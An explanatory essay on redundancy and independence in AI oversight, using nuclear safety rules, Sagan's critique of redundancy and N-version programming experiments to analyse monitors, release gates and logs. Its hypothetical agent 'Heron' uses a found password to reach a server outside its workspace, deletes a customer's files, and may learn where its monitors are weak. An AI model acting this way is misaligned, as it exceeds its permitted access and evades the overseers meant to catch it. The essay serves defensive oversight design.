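# Redundancy and independence in the oversight of AI systems

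## What oversight functions do, and what redundancy and independence mean

Oversight functions are tasks meant to check an AI system rather than run or improve it. Companies that develop advanced AI models monitor what a model does while it works, decide at set points whether it may go into use, and keep records of its behaviour. Any of these functions can fail. Engineers in older fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight have long guarded against the failure of a safety function by providing it twice or more, which they call redundancy. They have found that a duplicate protects only to the extent that it does not fail together with the original, and they call this separateness independence. Independence is harder to achieve than duplication and much harder to verify, and a company can have several checks with little independence between them.

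### One model, from training to release

A hypothetical company is training a model, Heron, to work as an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. During training, Heron attempts thousands of programming tasks on the company's machines. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, watches its actions and perhaps its chain of thought, the reasoning text Heron writes before or between actions. Heron gets stuck on a task, finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to access a server outside its workspace. A working monitor blocks the command or raises an alert, and an engineer stops the run. If the monitor fails, the company loses the chance to step in while the harm is small, and the training process may even reward Heron for a solution that depended on the stolen password. The engineers will also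 assume that nothing happened, because they receive no alerts when the model behaves well either.

When training ends, Heron reaches a release gate, a decision point that a model must pass before the company's employees or the public can use it. Staff test Heron for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and somebody with authority reads the results and approves, refuses or asks for more safeguards. A company may well want separate gates for internal and public use, because a model that works on the company's own code can do damage before its public release. A gate can fail because the tests missed something or because the company put a launch date ahead of an objection. Either way, the company loses its last easy opportunity to hold the model back. It can later withdraw a model that it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

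Three weeks after release, a customer reports that Heron deleted a folder of accounts. Investigators turn to the log, the stored record of what Heron did (the log of a single run is a transcript). If the log is sound, they can establish which commands Heron ran, whether it did the same thing to other customers, and whether the monitor should have caught it. If the log is missing, or Heron was able to edit it, they have little besides Heron's own account of events. Losing a log does no immediate damage, but it hinders repairs to the other safeguards, because nobody can fix a monitor or a gate without finding out what got past it.

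The functions also depend on each other. Many monitors work from the log, and the people at the gate rely on a record of past alerts, so a fault in the logging software could leave every function without the information it needs at the same time.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Such a logging fault is a single point of failure, which is a component, person or decision whose failure alone disables the whole function. An executive who is the only person able to stop a release is another. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one way to perform the same function, so that the function continues if one fails. For Heron, this could be another monitor, another signature at the gate, or a copy of the log on a machine that Heron cannot reach.

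How much redundancy helps depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection. The paper covers methods for training models to behave well and leaves out monitoring, but the calculation applies to any set of stacked checks.

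A common-cause failure occurs when several redundant parts fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, split the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault, such as an error in a specification. The coupling factor is what exposes all the parts to that fault, such as a shared design, hardware, software, staff, procedures or location. Suppose both of Heron's monitors are AI models fine-tuned from one base model, whose training data contained almost nothing in a certain obscure scripting language. The gap in the data is the root cause, and the common base model is the coupling factor. Adding training examples in that language would close only this gap, for both monitors. Replacing one monitor's base model would give some protection against undiscovered gaps, which is why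 engineers look for coupling factors even where they know of no fault.

Diversity is the practice of building redundant checks in different ways so that they share fewer causes of failure. A company might pair an AI monitor with a short program that blocks any connection to an unlisted address. The program cannot assess Heron's intentions and will miss a great deal, but an argument that persuades the AI monitor will have no effect on it. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because unlike parts make a system more complex and give maintenance staff more opportunities for error.

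Shared causes are also different from cascades, in which one part's failure brings down the next. If one of Heron's monitors crashes, and the other takes on its whole workload and crashes too, no common fault struck both. Standard definitions of common-cause failure exclude cascades. The distinction matters less for a company that wants its checks to survive each other's failures, since it has to guard against both shared causes and cascades.

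### Independence from the system, and independence between checks

People use the word "independent" for two properties that are easy to confuse. Independence from the system means that neither the system being examined nor anyone who gains from a favourable result can alter the overseer, pressure it or withhold information from it. Independence between checks means that the failure of one check does not make another check more likely to fail.

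A company can have either without the other. If two outside firms with no stake in Heron's success test it with the same public set of questions, both will miss whatever the questions leave out. A human reviewer and a simple blocking program share few technical weaknesses, but if the manager who has promised Heron to customers by the end of the month controls both, neither is independent of the people who gain. The manager is also a coupling factor, since one decision could switch off both checks.

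Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of an AI audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales. The first covers who controls the auditor, and runs from self-review to an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the developer. The second covers the components that the auditor and the audited system share, such as the model family, tools and hosting. The third covers who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. So an audit by someone a regulator appoints and pays may earn a 3 on the first scale, but it gets no more than a 1 overall if the evidence consists of logs the developer controls. The rule is severe, and it hides differences between audits with the same lowest grade. But it blocks the common inference that the evidence is reliable because the auditor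 is in good standing.

Software engineers have distinguished kinds of independence for longer. Verification checks whether a program matches its specification, validation checks whether it does the job its users need, and on critical projects a team other than the developers does both. The engineering association IEEE (2025) published the current edition of IEEE 1012, the standard for this work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses an earlier edition, with exceptions, for the safety systems of nuclear plants. A Malaysian government handbook, JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, draws on the standard when it requires the checking team to have technical, managerial and financial independence. The fullest explanation of these terms is in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of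 Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software.

Technical independence requires people who took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. For Heron, it would mean that the builders of the second monitor did not help train the model and do not use the training team's test software. If they do use it, and the software cuts off the last lines of long transcripts, both teams will miss whatever Heron did there. The Shuttle review accepted that separate tools are sometimes impractical, and asked for extra tests of the shared tools in those cases.

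Managerial independence means that the checking team belongs to a separate organisation from the one that develops the system, and that the team decides what to examine, which methods to use, what schedule to follow and which problems to pursue. The committee also wanted findings to go to the developers and senior management at the same time, which makes it harder for anyone to soften them before senior management sees them. Even a skilled team evaluating Heron lacks this kind of independence if the head of the launch can remove a test because it would take another fortnight.

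Financial independence puts the checking team's budget under outside control, so that nobody in development can divert the money or threaten to. For AI evaluators, the budget includes computing time, which the training team may want back in the week before a launch. Where the checker is an outside firm, financial independence also concerns ownership and careers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors hold no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, that public registers list their conflicts of interest, and that people who move between auditor and developer wait out a cooling-off period. Where a long wait would exclude too many people with the necessary skills, it suggests that recent employees work on narrow technical tasks while others lead. NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's own software, is stricter. It bars the checker from belonging to any company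 associated with the developer and rules out even a perceived conflict of interest.

These three kinds of independence mostly protect checks from the developer's influence. Only technical independence does much to make the checks independent of each other, and only if each checking team is also separate from the other checking teams. The definitions don't state this condition.

### The arithmetic of a second monitor

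Suppose Heron's monitor misses 10% of bad events, and the company adds a second monitor with the same miss rate. If their failures are independent, both miss the same event in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases.

Reliability engineers adjust this figure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most widely used method of its kind. It splits the failures of each part into a shared portion and an individual portion. Beta (β) is the fraction that is shared. If one monitor misses a proportion p of bad events, then for n monitors

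P(all miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If each monitor misses 10% of bad events and 30% of those misses come from a shared cause, the shared portion is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the individual portion is 0.07. Two monitors together then miss 0.03 + 0.07² = 3.5% of bad events, three and a half times the 1% that independent monitors would miss. When one monitor misses an event, the chance that the other also misses it is about 35%, compared with 10% if they were independent.

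A third monitor with the same weakness brings the result to 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3.0%. Adding more would hardly change it, because they would all miss the same 3% for the same reason. If the company instead keeps two monitors and makes them different enough to cut the shared fraction from 30% to 10%, they miss 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.8%. At these values, the money for a third monitor is better spent on making the existing two less alike. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same model to AI auditors with a slightly different formula, in which individual failures occur only when the shared cause has not occurred. Their version also gives 3.5% for two monitors, and adding monitors cannot bring it below 3%.

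Nobody can look up the right value of β for a pair of AI monitors. For industrial equipment, engineers often estimate it with a checklist. One that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores eight factors, including separation, similarity and training, and gives the most weight to procedures. The worst possible score corresponds to a β of 30%. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores seem arbitrary and are not explained. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, rather than measure, a shared fraction of 90% for an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits. If two of Heron's monitors were that closely related, together they would miss 9% of bad events, and adding the second would have reduced the share missed by only one percentage point.

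The model makes strong assumptions. It treats the monitors as identical, with equal miss rates. It assumes the shared cause disables every monitor at once, whereas a real fault might disable two of three, so it somewhat understates the value of a third monitor. It also treats the individual portions as fully independent, although Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that reviewers with no common component still tend to miss the same hard cases, and AI models from different makers also share some of their mistakes. Finally, Fleming's model describes equipment that breaks down at a steady rate, but Heron is a different kind of hazard. If training rewards whatever goes unnoticed, or if Heron learns where its monitors are weak, bad events will be concentrated among those that both monitors miss, and 3.5% will be too optimistic.

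### How alerts and approvals combine

All these figures are based on the assumption that a single alert is enough to stop Heron, a design choice that increases false alarms. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, independently of the other. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Bad events missed, failures independent | Bad events missed, 30% shared | False alarms |
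|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Two monitors, any alert stops the run | 1% | 3.5% | about 4% |
| Two monitors, both must alert | 19% | 16.5% | 0.04% |
| Three monitors, two must alert | 2.8% | 4.4% | about 0.1% |

If an alert from either monitor stops the run, two monitors catch more bad events than one would, but they nearly double the false alarms. On 100,000 harmless actions a day, interruptions rise from 2,000 to almost 4,000. If both monitors must alert to stop the run, false alarms nearly vanish, but the pair misses more bad events than a single monitor would, because a miss by either one lets the run continue.

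Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise in engineering. It looks excellent when failures are independent, but the gain shrinks when they share a cause. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that in the beta-factor model, shared causes add the same amount to the failure probability whether a system needs one working part of two or two of three. The failure probabilities of 3.5% for one of two and 4.4% for two of three both include the same 3% from shared causes, which no voting rule can remove.

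A company can also attach different consequences to different rules, so that one alert pauses Heron for a closer look and two alerts end the run. This works only if someone takes that closer look, and people tend to look less carefully when they know there is another check.

Release gates follow the same logic with the direction reversed. Suppose two reviewers examine Heron, and each has a 10% chance of approving an unsafe model. If either can veto, an unsafe model gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time with independent errors and 3.5% with the shared cause from before. If one approval suffices, adding the second reviewer raises the chance that an unsafe model gets through from 10% to 19% with independent errors. A project leader who knows the reviewers' habits can also choose which of them to ask.

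When either reviewer can veto a release, safe models are delayed more often. A company makes few release decisions compared with the thousands of actions it monitors every day, so it can tolerate a higher rate of wrong refusals in release decisions than of false alarms in monitoring. However, each refusal costs the company far more, and the pressure to overturn it will be greater. If one executive can overturn any veto, that executive is a single point of failure, even with two reviewers.

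### What a second team needs from the first

In practice, a second team cannot be as remote from the people who built Heron as this arithmetic might suggest. It needs access to the model and its logs, at least some of the developers' tools, and detailed knowledge of how Heron behaves, and the developers have most of that knowledge. Each of these can reduce the independence that made the second team worth having.

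The National Academies chapter describes four ways software projects have arranged independent checking. In the classical form, an outside team reports to a part of the customer's organisation that is not directly involved in development. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one laboratory write the software and another verify it. In the modified form, a separate company does the checking under the same organisation that directs and pays the developers. An internal team works for the developer but answers to different managers. An embedded team answers to the same level of management as the developers, uses their checklists and attends their reviews, and the committee thought it barely counted as independent. In AI, "embedded assessor" has a different meaning. It refers to an outsider who examines a developer's models from within the company while employed by someone else. A safety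 team inside an AI company corresponds at best to the internal form.

Checking teams that work close to developers have advantages. The US Air Force told the committee that outside verification had caught errors that would otherwise have escaped, and that the presence of a capable checking team made developers more careful. But it had found that the further the team was from daily work, the later its findings arrived. The Air Force spoke from experience and gave no figures, though its account is easy to believe, and for a monitor that has minutes to stop an agent, a late finding may be useless. Internal and embedded teams also learn the system faster and cost less. However, they feel pressure from their colleagues, and the committee warned that an embedded team may unknowingly approve a faulty group decision.

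How much access a checker needs is partly an empirical question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size, a proxy for computing power. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access to internals for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted the answer to a different input. The first level of internal access also brought the crucial gain in catching lies by large language models, while more data and computing power brought modest gains.

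Two of these three tests used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to the oversight of an agent like Heron. They do suggest that a checker can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries and more computing power, and so remain independent. The exception is detecting a developer's manipulation of the evidence, a task for which one would especially want an outsider. Goyal and colleagues found the least substitute there for access that only the developer can grant.

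## Nuclear plants: separate safety channels, and how extra guards can backfire

A nuclear power plant has separate equipment for running the reactor and for shutting it down when something goes wrong. US regulators have required the shutdown equipment to be both redundant and independent since 1971, so the industry has had decades to learn how each property can fail. Plants also employ armed guards, and a dispute over whether more guards make a plant safer has shown that redundancy works differently when the parts are people.

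### Four channels and a vote

The reactor protection system compares a handful of physical quantities, such as pressure and coolant flow, with fixed limits. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure each quantity, and each channel has its own sensor, cables and electronics. A channel sends a trip signal when its reading crosses the limit. If two of the four channels send a trip signal, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core, without needing an operator's approval. The rods then drop into the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction.

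With this rule, one faulty channel can neither shut the plant down by itself nor prevent a shutdown. Technicians can also take a channel out of service for testing while the other three continue with two-out-of-three voting. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing when the reactor needs it. The system fails only if at least three channels fail, and if their failures are independent, the chance of that is about four in a million. If 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, that cause alone gives the system a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, about 250 times as high, and better sensors would barely reduce it.

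The US General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for these systems in water-cooled plants. Criterion 21, as published in the government's online regulations (eCFR, June 2026), requires enough redundancy and independence that no single failure causes the loss of the protection function. Taking a channel out of service must not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the plant can demonstrate acceptable reliability in some other way. Operators must be able to test each channel separately while the reactor runs, so that they notice when a redundant channel has failed. Heron's monitors also need to be tested separately while in use.

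The criteria count the loss of several components as a single failure if one occurrence caused it, so a designer cannot dismiss the loss of two channels to one burst pipe as an unlikely coincidence. Criterion 22 adds that natural events, maintenance, testing and accidents must not defeat the redundant channels together, and it asks for diversity "to the extent practical". Criterion 26 requires, without that qualification, two independent means of controlling the nuclear reaction that work on different principles. Only one of them has to use control rods.

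The criteria have a gap in the area that matters most for redundancy. Their introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still lacked specific requirements. The item was in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the notice that adopted the criteria, and it remained in the introduction 55 years later. Regulators have addressed parts of the problem in other rules but have never issued a general requirement.

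### Keeping control away from protection

The control system adjusts the reactor to produce the power the operator wants. Criterion 24 requires plants to separate it from the protection system because a fault in a shared sensor can affect both. Suppose a sensor that measures the water level in a steam generator for both systems sticks at a high reading. The control system cuts the water supply and the real level falls, but the protection channel that relies on the sensor can't detect the drop. If the plant has three channels and needs two trip signals, one further failure leaves a single working channel, and the reactor won't shut down automatically. With four channels, two would still work, which is enough to trigger the shutdown.

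Criterion 24 allows the control and protection systems to share parts if the protection system still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after any shared part fails or is out for repair. It also limits connections between the two systems. A control system that could switch off protection would not meet the criterion, because one fault in the control system could then both start an accident and remove the defence against it.

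Heron's company faces the same problem if its monitor reads only a log that Heron's own software writes. A bug that makes the software run a command twice and record it once would cause damage and hide it from the monitor. By analogy, the remedy is a second record, made by the machine that runs the commands. Criterion 23 requires a plant's protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state that the plant has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or its connections. For Heron, the equivalent precaution would be to hold commands when the monitor is unreachable.

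### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing gaps around cables that passed through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building, and using a candle flame to look for air leaks. The draught drew the flame into the foam sealant, and the fire spread along the cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety.

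Unit 1 had several emergency core cooling systems, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to disable the systems. The operators shut the reactor down, but a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so they still had to keep the core covered with water. They did this with pumps that the designers had not intended for that emergency, and the fuel was not damaged.

The shutdown and the cooling needed different things from the cables. Control rods go in when the equipment holding them out loses its signal, but a cooling pump needs both power and a working control circuit. AI monitors differ in a similar way. A broken monitor stops Heron if Heron must wait for its approval before each command, but leaves Heron unsupervised if the monitor has to send an alert to stop a run. Requiring approval is safer but slower, so a company will probably want to reserve it for the more dangerous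 commands.

The design criteria already required plants to locate safety equipment so as to minimise the effects of fire, but they gave no distances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added distances in its 1980 fire rules, Appendix R. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal text, *Appendix R to Part 50*, the rules apply to plants operating before January 1, 1979. Where redundant shutdown equipment shares a fire area, the plant can separate the two sets with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. It can instead leave 20 feet between them with nothing combustible in the gap, or enclose one set in a one-hour barrier, but both of these options also require fire detectors and automatic suppression. The distance is meant to give those systems time to work. The European standard summarised in iTeh Standards' *Nuclear power plants* applies physical separation to cables as well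 as instruments.

Distance was relatively easy to regulate because an inspector can measure it. An AI company's equivalent of the shared cable route might be a login service or cloud account that two monitors both depend on, and a physical inspection would not reveal that dependence.

### When the extra part does the damage

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against assuming that this would help. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that redundancy can make a system less safe, and that people will miss this if they calculate the benefits of extra guards the way they would for spare pumps.

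Part of his argument concerns machinery. In extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40% of an aircraft's engine failures are explosions or fires that destroy the other engines. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but makes the arithmetic easy, a one-engine aircraft crashes 10% of the time and a two-engine aircraft 8.2% of the time. The figure rises to 11.5% with three engines and 15.1% with four, because each engine has a 4% chance of destroying the aircraft.

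In the beta-factor model, adding parts eventually stops helping but never does harm. In Sagan's example, the parts themselves create a danger that grows with their number. A company that adds monitors to Heron should therefore consider what each monitor could break as well as what it could miss.

A safety part damaged the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Its designers had added zirconium plates beneath the core to help spread out molten fuel in a meltdown. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The plates were an additional safeguard rather than a duplicate, so the accident counts against adding safety equipment carelessly more than against redundancy itself. Monitoring software can also cause failures, as it did in an outage at OpenAI.

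Each new guard might be an insider who helps attackers defeat the other guards, and who knows the patrol times and has the keys. If, for illustration, each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, reports that in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thieves were insiders or had help from insiders. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure doesn't measure how likely any one guard is to steal, because it leaves out how many guards there were.

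The danger an insider adds depends on what the extra guard can do. If Heron's second monitor can only raise alerts, and any alert stops the run, a corrupted monitor is no worse than a missing one, apart from its false alarms. If the monitor also holds passwords to the company's servers, or can clear the first monitor's alerts, the company has given Heron something new to attack.

### People who know there is a backup

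Unlike pumps, people and organisations know when they have backups. Sagan pointed out that they may do less as a result, which he called social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, gives an example from 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the first one's identification, but he could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

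Suppose one reviewer reads transcripts of Heron's work and misses 10% of the bad ones. The company hires a second reviewer, both begin to skim because each relies on the other, and each now misses 35%. Together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, so the company pays a second salary and catches fewer bad transcripts than before.

Two reviewers do better than the original one as long as each has a miss rate below the square root of the original rate. If the original reviewer missed 10%, the break-even point is 31.6%, so each reviewer would have to miss more than three times as often before the pair did worse. This assumes that their misses are independent. If 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, the break-even point falls to about 24%.

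A company could easily overlook the change if it tracked only the combined result. It would need around 3,000 known bad transcripts under each arrangement to tell a 12% miss rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence, but only about 40 to see that one reviewer's miss rate had gone from 10% to 35%. So it makes sense to score each reviewer separately, on planted cases, even if the company cares only about what the pair catches.

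Whether slackening cancels the benefit of an extra guard depends heavily on how it grows as guards are added. In the model Sagan used, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, also started at 75% but had each additional guard reduce effectiveness by either 15% or 5% of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards act independently.

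| Guards | 15 points less per added guard | 15% less per added guard | 5% less per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a force of six guards is useless, which is hard to reconcile with the many sites that employ far more. Bunn considered the gentler curves more plausible for this reason, though large guard forces are evidence only of what their managers believe. All three curves show a benefit from adding a second guard, but they differ beyond that point. Bunn acknowledged that no public data could settle which curve is right.

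He suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with equipment like laser-tag guns. But guards know when an exercise is under way, so they won't slacken during it. A company testing Heron's reviewers is better placed because it can plant transcripts in their ordinary work and tell only some reviewers that a colleague will check the case again.

### Taking more risk because there is a backup

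Sagan's remaining argument is that people offset extra safety by taking more risk. He applied it to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, and the second was meant to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would stiffen the first ring. In the extracts that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan recounts that four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold then stiffened as well.

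Other explanations of the decision include pressure to launch, which the official inquiry stressed, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan's argument that the managers were following rules under which NASA had gradually come to accept the problem. The managers' testimony partly supports Sagan, since they discussed the backup and found it reassuring, but it cannot show that they would have waited if there had been only one ring. Reviewers at Heron's release gate could reason the same way, approving a doubtful model because monitors will be watching it, while the monitoring team assumes that the gate would have stopped anything dangerous.

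### The reply from reliability engineers

Several specialists thought Sagan had gone too far. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls, and used service records from airliner engines to illustrate both cascading failures and failures with a shared cause. An exploding engine starts a cascade, which a firewall between the engines may stop without removing an engine. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to the problem and preferred to start by assessing the risks. He also doubted whether a guard counts as a redundant part, since a single guard may be unable to do the whole job.

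Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, derived a boundary for how much redundancy is worth having as shared causes of failure become more common, then adjusted it for cost. They called general criticism of redundancy "misguided" and thought the effort would be better spent finding and reducing the shared causes.

Bunn made the most practical objections. Guards who expected to be outnumbered told interviewers that they would probably run, so a larger force might make each guard more willing to fight. More staff can also help contain an insider by allowing the site to require two people for any critical task. A single traitor would be disastrous in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of twenty. But Bunn also added some harms that Sagan had left out, such as exhausted guards working longer shifts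 and hurried background checks on new recruits.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's mechanisms into a computer simulation in which managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Infiltration alone made the policy backfire. The site's capacity to supervise its guards stayed fixed while their number grew, so infiltrators became more common, security fell, and the managers hired again. Slackening made this worse. Extra risk-taking did not cause a reversal by itself but left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it does not show that any real site behaves this way. The result also depends on supervision failing to keep up with hiring.

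Sagan warned that redundancy can backfire but did not estimate how often, so much of this criticism is compatible with what he wrote. The engineers have the stronger argument about equipment, because a designer can usually find the dangerous interaction and block it. Sagan's warning is more convincing when applied to people, whose reliability can change when a colleague is added.

### From reactors to AI agents

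The nuclear rules about structure apply most directly to AI. A company can keep the monitor's inputs separate from Heron's software, make commands wait when a monitor fails, and test each monitor by itself, all without knowing how likely any failure is. The findings about human reviewers should apply too, since they are about people. An ordinary program runs the same way after a second one is added, but the engineer who sets its alarm threshold might become less careful.

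An agent like Heron may learn where its monitors are weak, so a plant's guards are a closer comparison for those monitors than its sensors are. A pipe is no more likely to burst because two sensors would both miss it. Bunn noted that security designers hire mock attackers because they have to protect against intelligent people who may think of an attack the designers did not. American nuclear sites must also be able to defeat a specified number of attackers with specified abilities, and regulators raised that requirement for power plants in 2003. An AI company would have to revise its equivalent with almost every new model.

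The other large difference is that nuclear engineers have decades of failure data on valves, pumps and relays of much the same kind. A report on the NRC's website discusses replacing requirements for redundancy, diversity and independence with an overall reliability target. That would be premature for AI, because nobody could yet show that a monitor met such a target, and a figure measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's. The structural requirements are worth keeping until there is better reliability data.

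AI companies have one advantage over plant operators. They can put ten thousand recorded runs through two monitors and count how many bad ones both miss. They can repeat this as often as they like without endangering anyone, but the count will cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to include.

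## Programs and AI models that make the same mistakes

In the 1970s, some software engineers proposed that separate teams each write their own version of the same critical program, so that a computer could run every version and use the answer most of them gave. This approach, called N-version programming, relies on the versions failing independently. Experiments showed that they don't, and language models also share errors. A company that buys a second AI monitor to catch what its existing one misses may therefore find that both miss some of the same problems.

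### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with each other. The program checked simulated radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

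To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each student got a different set, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million new cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its outputs was wrong.

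The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed in just under 1% of cases, and the average program failed in about 700 cases per million. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed, and in two of those cases eight failed.

Some joint failures will happen by luck, so the researchers worked out how many to expect. If the programs fail independently, with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, then

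P(none fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fail) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

and whatever probability remains is the chance that two or more fail. With the observed failure rates, that comes to about 126 cases in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The count would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 11, so 1,255 is some 100 standard deviations too high. For 99% confidence that the programs were not independent, 2.33 would have been enough.

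Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One program, written by a student at the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Each time, a program written by a student across the country at the University of California, Irvine, failed as well. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million tests, so if the two programs had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure.

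### Why separate authors failed together

Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The code around this fault differed between programs, so one failed 231 times and another 37 times, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input.

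Two programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing a mistake if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee developed this idea mathematically in 1985. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and any program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, and if two programs failed independently, they would fail together once in a million inputs. Because both find the same inputs hard, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or once in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often, even if their programmers have never met. Two vendors that have never shared code or data could therefore sell Heron's company monitors that miss the same transcripts, because those transcripts are hard to judge.

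Another possible reason, suggested by Knight and Leveson, is that testing catches individual slips but misses the misconceptions that many people share. If so, the faults that survive in well-tested programs would be more alike than the faults in poor ones.

### The dispute over building several versions

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was the leading advocate of N-version programming. He and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used classroom programmers, a casual process and a small problem. In one of their own experiments, with six versions in six programming languages, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

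In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, and that their critics had published no test of independence. The six-language teams had also worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms, which left them less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics had run the independence test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, although all these experiments used students and small programs.

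Their own figures show a large benefit from using several versions, and they had never claimed that doing so was useless. When three of their programs voted, the majority failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program, a reduction by a factor of about 17. With independent programs that had the same individual failure rates, the majority would have failed about once in a million.

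For most purposes, that improvement easily justifies two extra programs. But it is no basis for certifying an airliner, because US regulators want a critical system to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

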